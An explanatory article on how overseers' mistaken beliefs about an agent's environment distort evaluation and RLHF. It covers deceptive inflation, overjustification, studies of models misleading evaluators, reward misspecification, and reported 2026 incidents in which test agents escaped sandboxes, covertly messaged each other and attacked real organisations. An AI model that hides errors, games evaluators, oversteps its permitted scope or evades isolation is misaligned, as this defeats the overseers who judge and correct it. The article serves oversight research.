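# How overseers' mistaken beliefs about an AI agent's environment undermine oversight

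## What an overseer has to know about an agent's environment

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps using tools, for example to run commands on a computer or browse the web. Its overseer is the person, team or automated system that judges, rewards, permits or stops what it does. Overseers seldom see everything that happens while an agent works, so they rely on beliefs about its environment, such as that a test machine has no internet connection or that a log lists every error. When such a belief is false, even a careful overseer can reward bad behaviour, miss it or misinterpret it.

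*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives two small examples in which an agent is asked to install software. In both, the agent types commands, the computer copies the output of each command into a log file, and an evaluator (an overseer who gives scores) sees only the log. In the first example, the agent is asked to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The agent can add a few characters to the install command that make the computer discard all error messages. If the log then contains nothing about CUDA, either the agent never tried to install it, or the installation failed and the error message was discarded. In the second example, the agent is asked to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. An empty log is therefore equally consistent with a successful installation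 and with no attempt.

An evaluator who is unsure how the installer behaves cannot tell from a blank log whether the installation succeeded, failed silently, or was never attempted. The evaluator chooses between these readings based on prior beliefs about the installer and the agent.

That choice can shape what the agent does later. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more frequent when reward follows it and less frequent when a penalty does. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gains reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. For many tasks nobody can write the reward down as a rule, so developers derive it from people's judgments, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a simple form, an evaluator looks at the records of two attempts and picks the better one. From many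 such choices, a second model learns to predict the evaluator's preferences by scoring each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that its attempts score higher. Suppose that two attempts at installing CUDA both fail, and that one of them hides the error. The evaluator prefers the attempt with the clean log, and training pushes the agent towards hiding errors, although nobody asked for deception and the evaluator answered honestly. Lang and colleagues calculated how suspicious of blank logs the evaluator has to be before hiding errors no longer increases the agent's reward.

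### The environment and the records

An agent's environment is everything its actions can affect or draw on, including files, networks, online services, people and other agents. What an agent can do there depends partly on its tools. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list memory, a computer interface and web browsers as typical tools. They call the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding".

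Developers usually train and test agents inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a slide deck. This isolation can be partial. For some tasks, OpenAI turned off internet access but still let the sandboxes contact an internal server so that agents could install software packages.

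When the agent finishes, a scorer decides whether it did the task. The scorer can be a person, a program that runs tests, or another AI model working from a list of criteria. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it a grader. The transcript records the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought), its actions and the output of its tools. The chain of thought is often the most informative part, since a plan can appear there before the agent acts on it, but it may also leave out much of what drives the agent's behaviour. A monitor is a system that reads transcripts or other traces of activity, during the run or afterwards, and flags or blocks what looks wrong. Scorers and monitors are also overseers under the definition above, and the people who design them build their own assumptions about the environment into them.

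### Five parts of an environment model

An overseer's environment model is the set of beliefs they hold about the agent's environment, whether written down or just assumed. Nobody holds beliefs about the complete state of a computer network, and Lang and colleagues suggest that a practical description of evaluators should include only their expectations about features that affect the reward. In the example, those features would be whether the package works and what the agent did to the machine. Most of the trouble comes from beliefs nobody thought to write down. The 26 accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected from AI researchers include systems that did things their developers had thought impossible. A developer may have a limit in mind but never build it, so nothing stops the agent from exceeding it.

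Most basically, an overseer has to know the agent's affordances, which are the things it can do in its environment, whether or not anyone intended them. Tests of programming skill often give the agent a copy of a software project that contains a bug and ask for a repair. The copy may include the project's version history, and the history may include the repair that human programmers made later. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which agents looked up later versions of the code this way. An evaluator who assumes the copy contains only the code from before the repair has overlooked this affordance, and will mistake looking up the repair for programming skill.

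An overseer also has to know what effects the agent's actions have. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that finishes by saying it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. An overseer who assumes that the booking step always creates a reservation will count this as a success. Other actions can do more than the overseer expects. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a programming agent gets the same failing mark whether it fails because of a small syntax error or by deleting a whole branch of the project. An overseer who assumes that a failed attempt leaves the environment unchanged will see no difference between the two failures.

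The overseer also needs to know what the records include and omit. People who used ChatGPT with web browsing in 2024 could rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but they did not see the web pages the model had read. Lang and colleagues noted that OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on such ratings. A user who assumed that an answer fairly represented those pages was treating a partial record as complete. Professional evaluators have a related difficulty, because an agent's instructions come partly from the test, partly from the scaffolding and partly from the company that supplies the model. Kirgis and colleagues describe it as a task in itself to work out exactly what the agent saw.

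An overseer also has to know how the task can be solved and how the scorer marks it. Suppose a designer rewards a cleaning robot for reducing visible clutter, believing that a room with nothing lying about is tidy. The robot can then earn its reward by putting things in the wrong cabinets or under tables, as Dharna and colleagues observe. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. Mistakes about scoring can also penalize good work. Anthropic mentions a test set in which a task asked for a script without specifying where to save it, but the scorer looked for the file in one particular place, so an agent that did the job properly could fail.

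Finally, an overseer has to know who else is present. Test authors invent companies and people, and in some customer service tests a second language model plays the customer. An author can easily invent a name that somebody already has. In one of Anthropic's tests, the fictional target company shared its name with a live website. Overseers can be just as wrong about other agents. OpenAI meant most of its agents to work in isolation from one another, but some of them used the package server as a message board.

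These beliefs depend on one another. An overseer who believes that a machine has no internet connection will also believe that no stranger can receive the agent's messages, that an attack on a company's website hits only a mock-up, and that the agent cannot look up the answers. If the machine is online, those other beliefs are unfounded. But knowing what an agent can reach does not ensure that the overseer is right about the rest of its environment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, knew that its test machines were online because it had connected them so that agents could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, it did not anticipate that agents would use the connection to act against real people.

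### Three faults that are easy to confuse

When an agent does harm, or passes a test without doing the job, an overseer's false belief is only one possible cause. The agent may instead be wrong about the environment, meaning that its reasoning and actions fit a false description of it. Or the agent may be right about the environment and still act badly.

The evaluator who takes a blank log for a successful installation is mistaken about the environment, but the agent need not be. The prompt is a common source of agents' errors. AISI found that a mistake in some of its prompts had led the agent to conclude, incorrectly, that it had to go beyond the permitted scope to solve the task. Agents can also misjudge how they will be scored. Some of OpenAI's agents already had the right answer but kept attacking outside systems, because published code had led them to expect a check that OpenAI's scorer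 did not make. An agent can also act badly when it knows the facts. One of OpenAI's agents wrote that an attack on an outside firm was "arguably unauthorized", and the intrusion went ahead.

These faults need different repairs. If the overseer was wrong, somebody has to inspect the sandbox, the logs or the scorer, and retraining the agent won't correct the overseer's false belief. If a bad prompt misled the agent, correcting the prompt may be enough. If the agent was well informed and still acted badly, it will need further training, although a tighter sandbox limits the damage in the meantime.

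One event can involve all three, as happened in a group of hacking tests at Anthropic. The prompts told the Claude models that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that they did, and that neither the company nor the partner that built the tests knew. An internal research model mistook the live internet for a replica and broke into a real company's system. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, though in most of Anthropic's later reruns it kept going. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway.

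Even these cases are hard to sort into honest mistakes and misconduct. Opus 4.7 had treated the company as part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so some of what looks like knowing misconduct rested on a false assumption about permission. The opposite problem arose with a third model, Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour fits human intentions. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against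 it. A false belief that an agent reaches by discounting evidence falls somewhere between an honest mistake and misconduct, and the agent's chain of thought alone is poor evidence of which it is closer to.

### The 2026 disclosures and the overseer's tasks

Anthropic's disclosure was one of three that summer. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that models in an internal test had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. On August 4, AISI reported that in 10 of 122 runs of one test, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet by exploiting flaws in the controls meant to isolate them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that internet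 access was already open in the other two cases, by accident at Anthropic's partner and by design at AISI.

To guard against such errors, an overseer has to list what the agent can reach before the run and test that list on the actual machines, because the prompt and the plan may both be wrong. The overseer also has to check that an agent can solve the task in the intended way and that the scorer rewards that solution and not a shortcut. During the run, somebody has to watch the agent and connect warning signs that different people may see. If the records don't show everything that happened, the overseer can question the agent, but must then test whether its account of its environment is reliable. The overseer also has to find out what the evaluators themselves believe, including what they take a blank log to mean.

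## How a false belief about the environment becomes wrong feedback

An evaluator's interpretation of a blank log affects the agent only through the scores and comparisons the evaluator gives. Lang and colleagues started from what an evaluator sees and believes and derived what standard training then rewards. They proved that when training settles on the wrong behaviour, the agent's work looks better than it is, the agent has given up real value to make good work visible, or both.

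### What training on partial records rewards

The model represents the environment as a set of states. A state describes everything relevant at one moment, such as whether the machine has the right drivers and how the last command ended. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, written π.

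One attempt at a task produces a sequence of states, written s. Each state carries a reward, a number for how much the evaluator would value that state if they knew about it. The sum of these rewards is the true return, G(s). A policy's true performance, J(π), is its average true return, where P(s | π) is the probability that the policy produces the sequence s:

J(π) = Σ P(s | π) · G(s)

The evaluator sees only an observation of the sequence, O(s), such as a log. From it they form a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which is the probability they give to each sequence s′ that might lie behind the log. They then judge the attempt by its average return under that belief. This is the observed return:

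G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

Suppose a log fits both a success worth 10 and a failure worth −6, and the evaluator thinks they are equally likely. The observed return is then 2, whichever occurred.

To get from judgments to training, Lang and colleagues use a standard model of how people choose, called Boltzmann rationality. The evaluator usually picks the attempt that looks better, and does so more reliably the bigger the difference. The probability of preferring attempt s₁ to attempt s₂ is

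σ(β · (G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β measures how consistent the evaluator is. If β is 1, two attempts that look equally good each win half the time, and an attempt that looks better by 2 wins about 88% of the time.

Standard training assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it uses the same formula with G in place of G_obs. Given enough comparisons, the training system can estimate each choice probability. Because σ has an inverse, the system can then work back to the difference in return that would explain each probability. The differences it recovers are differences in G_obs, although it treats them as differences in G. It therefore learns G_obs plus a constant, and the constant has no effect on which policy ranks highest. Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy that maximises the average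 observed return:

J_obs(π) = Σ P(s | π) · G_obs(s)

The derivation also applies to direct preference optimization, a method that trains the agent on the comparisons without building a separate reward model.

In a blog post about the work, Lang and colleagues rearrange the sum to show how the two objectives differ. J weights the true return of each sequence by how often the sequence happens, while J_obs weights it by the average probability the evaluator assigns to the sequence having happened. A policy can therefore increase J_obs by making the evaluator believe that something good happened.

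### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can misjudge an attempt in either direction. The overestimation error of a sequence, E⁺(s), is the amount by which its observed return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error, E⁻(s), is the amount by which the observed return falls short, or zero if it doesn't. For any one sequence at least one of these errors is zero, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) equals G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over all the sequences that a policy produces gives

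average E⁺ − average E⁻ = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one that is optimal under the true objective J. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. It follows a philosophical account in which deception means systematically creating false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth.

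A policy shows overjustification if it has both a lower average underestimation error and a lower expected return J than the reference policy. Correcting an evaluator who underrates good work is normally welcome, but here the correction comes with a lower return. The paper compares this to a PhD student who has one hour a week with an advisor. Fifteen minutes on last week's work would leave time to plan the next steps, but the student spends the whole hour on last week's work. The advisor learns more about what the student has done, but they have no time left to plan, so the student makes less progress.

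The central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that is truly best, maximizing J but not J_obs, with one that only looks best, maximizing J_obs but not J. Relative to the truly best policy, the best-looking one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof compares the truly best policy with the best-looking one, which has a higher J_obs and a lower J. The difference J_obs − J is therefore larger for the best-looking policy. Since this difference equals average overestimation minus average underestimation, the best-looking policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. More overestimation, together with the higher J_obs, meets the definition of deceptive inflation, and less underestimation, together with the lower J, meets the definition of overjustification. The same argument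 applies whenever one policy looks better than another but is worse, so the result doesn't depend on training finding an exact optimum.

The theorem does not establish whether the best-looking policy will differ from the truly best one, or how much value is lost if it does. An overestimate also does not always cause training to select the wrong action. In one of the paper's small examples, training selects an action that looks better than it is but is still the best one available.

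### The driver installation in numbers

In the CUDA example, the agent first has to install Nvidia's drivers, which earns a reward of 1. A successful CUDA installation then earns 10, and a failed one earns −5. If the agent hides the failure by discarding error messages, it loses a further r, which is how much the evaluator would mind the hiding if they knew. CUDA installs successfully with probability p if the drivers are installed, and always fails if they aren't.

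The log is hard to interpret when it shows that the drivers were installed but contains nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped after installing the drivers, for a true return of 1, or it tried to install CUDA and hid the failure, for a true return of −4 − r. The evaluator assigns probability p_hide to the hidden failure, so the observed return of this log is 1 − p_hide(5 + r). For simplicity, Lang and colleagues use the same p_hide when the log is empty.

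The table gives J and J_obs for the six policies they compare. The last three columns set p to 0.5 and r to 1.

| Policy | J | J_obs | J | J_obs if p_hide = 0.5 | J_obs if p_hide = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −p_hide(5 + r) | 0 | −3 | −5.4 |
| Try CUDA without drivers, hide errors | −5 − r | −p_hide(5 + r) | −6 | −3 | −5.4 |
| Try CUDA without drivers, log errors | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
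| Install drivers, then stop | 1 | 1 − p_hide(5 + r) | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install drivers, then try CUDA, hide errors | 11 − (1 − p)(15 + r) | 11 − (1 − p)(10 + p_hide(5 + r)) | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Install drivers, then try CUDA, log errors | 11 − 15(1 − p) | 11 − 15(1 − p) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

With these numbers, the best policy is to install the drivers and then try CUDA with errors logged. Its J and J_obs are equal because the overseer can always tell from its log what happened. But if p_hide is 0.5, hiding errors appears to be worth 4.5, and training selects that policy although its true value is 3. The difference of 1.5 is the policy's average overestimation error, so the policy exhibits deceptive inflation.

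The two policies that try CUDA after the drivers succeed equally often and leave the same log when they do, so only their failures decide between them. A logged failure scores −4. A hidden one scores 1 − p_hide(5 + r). Hiding therefore stops paying once

p_hide > 5 / (5 + r)

When r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. An evaluator who thinks it 80% likely that a blank log conceals a failure would still train the agent to conceal failures, because the evaluator rates an agent that just stopped so far above one that made a visible error that even a 20% chance of the innocent explanation makes the blank log look better. When r is 10, the threshold falls to one third. When r is 0, meaning the evaluator doesn't mind hiding at all, the feedback favors hiding unless the evaluator is certain that the log conceals a failure.

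When CUDA is unlikely to install (p below one third), the best policy is to install the drivers and stop, but no level of suspicion leads the agent to do this. Trying CUDA with errors hidden always looks better than stopping, because a failure leaves the same blank log as stopping and a success is visible. Suspicion above the threshold stops the agent from hiding errors, but it then tries CUDA with errors logged. With p at 0.1, r at 1 and p_hide at 0.9, that policy has a true value of −2.5, compared with 1 for stopping. This is overjustification, because the agent runs an installation that will probably fail so that the visible failure shows it hid nothing.

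A small experiment with a simulated evaluator tested the threshold, with p fixed at 0.5 and r and p_hide varied. For each setting, a reward for every state was fitted to the evaluator's choice probabilities over all 28 pairs of possible sequences, and the best policy was then computed for the fitted rewards. The agent switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms the derivation, but the evaluator was a formula, so the experiment doesn't show how suspicious real people are.

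### Too much suspicion and too much trust

In the NumPy example, a successful installation leaves a blank log by default. Once Python is installed, successfully installing NumPy is worth 5 and failing is worth −1. The agent can turn on verbose logging, but the evaluator dislikes the long log this produces, so there is a penalty of r. When the log is blank, the evaluator believes with probability p_default that NumPy was installed without verbose logging, and with the remaining probability that the agent skipped NumPy.

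With p at 0.5 and r at 1 again, and value counted from the point where Python is installed, the quiet installation is truly worth 2, the verbose one 1.5, and skipping NumPy 0. An evaluator with little trust, whose p_default is 0.1, estimates these values as −0.25, 1.5 and 0.5, so the agent learns to produce the long log, although the quiet installation is worth more. An evaluator with a p_default of 0.9 estimates them as 1.75, 1.5 and 4.5, so the agent learns to skip NumPy and leave the log blank.

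The switch between the two comes at p_default = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5, which is 0.3 here. In the experiment, the agent's behaviour matched this formula except at four settings, where it used verbose logging although the formula predicted it would skip the installation.

Neither a trusting evaluator nor a suspicious one will get the agent to choose the quiet installation. If the installation succeeds, it leaves the same blank log as doing nothing, and if it fails, it leaves a visible error, so doing nothing looks better to both kinds of evaluator. Telling evaluators to be more sceptical would only replace one failure with the other. What they observe would have to change, for instance by having the installer print a short line when it succeeds.

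### Why a complete record is not enough

An evaluator with a complete record of an agent's actions can still misjudge them, because the value of an action usually depends on its effects, and the evaluator may have false beliefs about those. Suppose an evaluator reads every command an agent ran, including one they believe clears temporary files. If that command actually deletes customer records, they will score the run too high.

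Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, meaning the properties of an attempt that the evaluator cares about. An evaluator may see an entire attempt and still be wrong about its features. Their example is a mathematical proof that someone can read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct. They propose modeling what evaluators believe and using that model to reinterpret their feedback.

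*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes a related error in a learning system. A system with an inexact model of how the environment changes forms wrong beliefs about the environment's current state. It then uses those beliefs to compute features of each attempt, so the features are wrong too, and the error carries over into the reward it fits to people's preferences.

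An experiment with shopping assistants shows how an agent can exploit mistaken predictions. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to recommend products. Only the assistant could see a table of each product's features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and rated the assistant. The researchers measured satisfaction and true utility. Utility was −1 if the customer bought a product that didn't meet their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and otherwise higher the closer the price they paid was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

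When the evaluator rated the assistant right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell below zero. One assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the products had one, when none did. Liang and colleagues then had the evaluator rate the assistant only after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. Satisfaction and true utility rose together, and a study with human participants also found gains in both.

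The evaluator read the whole conversation in both versions but had to predict the outcome in only one. A simulated outcome can also be inaccurate, but the assistant's words don't influence it, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. However, because the product table was hidden from the customer, the experiment can't separate the effect of a missing fact from that of a bad prediction.

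Knowledge can also make up for missing observations, at least in an idealised case. Lang and colleagues consider an evaluator who knows the agent's exact policy, knows how the environment responds, and reasons perfectly about probabilities. For this evaluator, J_obs equals J even if every log is blank. They may misjudge a single run, but their beliefs are correct on average over all the runs the policy produces, so their overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

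In the CUDA example, the evaluator has to know how the agent behaves to interpret a log without CUDA correctly. If they know that the agent always tries CUDA and discards errors, the log means certain failure, so their p_hide is 1 and the policy's J_obs falls from 4.5 to its true value of 3. If they know that the agent always stops after the drivers, the same log calls for a p_hide of 0. Training keeps changing the agent, so a belief about its behavior that was accurate at the start can become false even if the environment stays the same. The paper describes the assumptions of this case as unrealistic.

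### A robot hand and a study with human evaluators

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's choices between pairs of short video clips to train agents in simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

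In another task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera. From that angle, this looked much like a grasp, so evaluators believed it was one and approved. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the trick worked, so the case is evidence that the failure can happen but not that it is common.

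Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a similar effect in language models. They trained one model with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice, and its reward came either from a general model of people's preferences or from one built for this task. The second model's reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

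The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had 3 minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes for each program, which they could run. They did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. Approval rose in all three setups, although correctness barely improved.

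| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators used the full three minutes on answers both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before, so they had not become lazier. The trained question-answering model backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass all the tests that evaluators wrote.

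The share of wrong outputs that people accept corresponds closely to overestimation error. If the true return is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the evaluator is always sure of their verdict, then the average overestimation error is the probability that an answer is both wrong and accepted. Lang and colleagues point out that if training raises approval without changing how often answers are right, evaluators must be accepting more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both. Wen and colleagues observed an increase in accepted wrong answers. But their evaluators had the passage or the code available and were mainly short of time, and the theory does not include time limits.

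Later work has weakened the study as evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage. The model being trained received only the beginning, which in 86–88% of cases contained too little information to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When they reran the original setup, the trained models gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

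Chandna and colleagues repeated the question task with general preferences, using a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passage. The reward hacking disappeared, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and the reward hacking did not return, so the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning may explain part of the difference.

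Their critique covers less of the programming result. Around 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics did not repeat that training or the human study. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents.

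On that defence, the reward model saw only part of the record, and the experiment illustrates what happens when such an evaluator trains an agent that also lacks the facts. Real people did accept more wrong answers from the resulting models, but the figures are a poor guide to how large the effect would be if both models had the information they needed during training.

### How much depends on the assumptions

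Theorem 4.5 requires that the same state always produce the same observation. A complete log meets this condition, but a log that sometimes loses lines or a spot check of randomly chosen steps does not. With random observations, the probability of each choice is an average over the different records the evaluator might have seen, and inverting σ no longer yields G_obs exactly. The proof then fails, but that is no reason to think the incentive to look good disappears. Lang and colleagues also assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment. Their model therefore leaves out agents that report on their own work, and such agents could also mislead the evaluator with false reports.

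The paper acknowledges that Boltzmann rationality doesn't describe people accurately. It calls the assumption optimistic and expects practical problems to be at least as bad. It also gives an example in which no other way for the evaluator to choose would help. An agent has three options, A, B and C. C is the best, but it occasionally turns into A by accident, and the evaluator can't tell the results of B and C apart. The agent doesn't learn to pick C, whichever result the evaluator's choices favour. If they favour the appearance that B and C share, the agent picks B, which produces it every time. If they favour the appearance of A, the agent picks A.

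Evaluators' choices also depend on what they think the agent can do. Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found in a study with human participants that beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly affect people's preferences and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. Some models of feedback assume that people judge a step by how well things would go if the agent acted perfectly from then on. In Dandekar's simulations, evaluators who assumed the agent would act perfectly often produced worse results than evaluators with other beliefs about it. Misjudging the agent's abilities can therefore distort feedback even when the evaluator understands the rest of the environment correctly.

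The theory assumes unlimited comparisons, so the training system can learn every choice probability exactly. A real reward model generalises from a limited number of choices, so it will differ from G_obs in ways the theory doesn't predict. It may also be unable to represent G_obs if it scores each state separately and adds up the results. Lang and colleagues set this complication aside for convenience and believe it does not change the basic picture. The installation experiments did score states separately, and they agreed with the theory except for the four settings in the NumPy example. More comparisons reduce the errors from having too few, but if the evaluator's beliefs stay the same, the system only gets closer to G_obs.

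## Why the same mistake costs more as agents improve

An overseer's false belief about an agent's environment does no harm until the agent does something for which the belief matters. If an overseer wrongly thinks a test machine is offline, but every agent so far has worked only with the files it was given, the mistake has never changed a score or affected anyone outside the test. A more capable agent tries more things, and some of them may use the connection, so the same mistake could then do both.

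### The selection argument

Suppose an agent compares several plans and carries out the one the overseer would score highest. Training that maximises J_obs, the average observed return, selects policies in the same way. A plan can score well because it is good or because the overseer overrates it, so picking the highest score favours both good plans and overrated ones. The more plans the agent compares, the more likely it is that the overseer badly overrates one of them.

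An invented case puts numbers on this. Say that 1 plan in 1,000 exploits a blind spot in the overseer's beliefs, and that any such plan outscores every honest one. If the agent draws N plans independently, the chance that at least one of them exploits the blind spot is

1 − 0.999^N

| Plans considered | Chance of at least one that exploits the blind spot |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
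| 10,000 | almost 100% |

Since the agent picks the highest score, this is also the chance that it carries out such a plan.

The more plans an agent considers, the more of these plans the overseer has to remove. If the overseer removes nine tenths of them, so that only 1 in 10,000 still works, an agent that considers 10,000 plans has a 63% chance of finding one. To hold the risk at 1%, the overseer would have to cut the share to about one in a million.

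The case assumes that the agent's plans are independent. Plans are often variations on one idea, so 10,000 of them may include fewer distinct ideas than the formula implies, but an agent that learns from failed attempts can do better than random search. The case also holds the share of exploiting plans fixed, although a better agent might produce a larger share, or a smaller one if its training discouraged them. Finally, it assumes that the agent chooses plans by score alone and that exploiting the blind spot always scores higher, which is false wherever an honest solution already gets full marks.

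Overrating by itself doesn't make more search harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a milder case, in which a plan's score is its true value plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution. On average, a plan's true value then exceeds the mean by

(score above the mean) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values and E the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, a plan that looks 4 points better than average is really 2 points better. The overseer gets less than the score promises, but a higher score still means a better plan. Further search does damage when the highest scores come mostly from large errors, as they do in the blind-spot case.

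### Abrupt changes in simulated tasks

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens when increasingly capable agents are trained on a flawed reward. They used four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Across these simulations, they wrote nine flawed rewards and paired each with a true reward representing what the designer wanted. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by factors of 100 to 10,000, trained the agents only on the flawed rewards, and then measured how they scored on both.

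Larger networks earned less true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the drop was abrupt. In one of them, the agent controls some of the cars that join a highway from a ramp. The designer wants short journeys but rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because cars on the highway far outnumber those on the ramp, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

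The designer's belief that faster traffic means shorter journeys was good enough for every small agent. Tests with small agents would have supported it, and a trend line through their results would not have predicted the change. Checking whether the two rewards usually move together might have exposed this flaw, since here they tended to move in opposite directions. But it would have missed others, because Pan and colleagues also saw the true reward fall where the two were positively correlated.

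Other kinds of capability besides size also mattered. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both the flawed and the true reward, then lowered the true one. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration left the flawed reward about the same and reduced the true one. More accurate information about infections had a similar but smaller effect in the COVID simulation.

In the other four cases, larger networks did no damage. One version of Riverraid rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew the plane better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised the score. A flawed reward can therefore still work as agents improve, and it is hard to predict which flaws will matter. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Each detection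 method they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

### How much optimisation a learned reward can bear

The rewards in those simulations were formulas, whereas Gao and colleagues studied rewards learned from comparisons, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators and treated its scores as the truth. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it using 90,000 of these comparisons.

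A language model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and the small reward model picked the one it scored highest. The researchers measured how far this selection moved the answers away from what the language model would normally write. Their measure, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the best of n answers, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The true score, counted from its starting point, followed the formula

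R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how fast selection improves the answers at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors erode that improvement. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a different curve that also rose and then fell. With larger reward models β was smaller, so the true score declined more slowly.

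A more capable agent may not always exploit a mistake more. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al.) compared language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The true score peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting model in both, and the gap between the apparent and the true score was nearly the same. The larger model started from better answers and gained less from selection. This suggests that the amount of search matters separately from the size of the model doing it, although the experiment covered only two sizes. The paper also warns that its models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the pattern may not hold for models that can.

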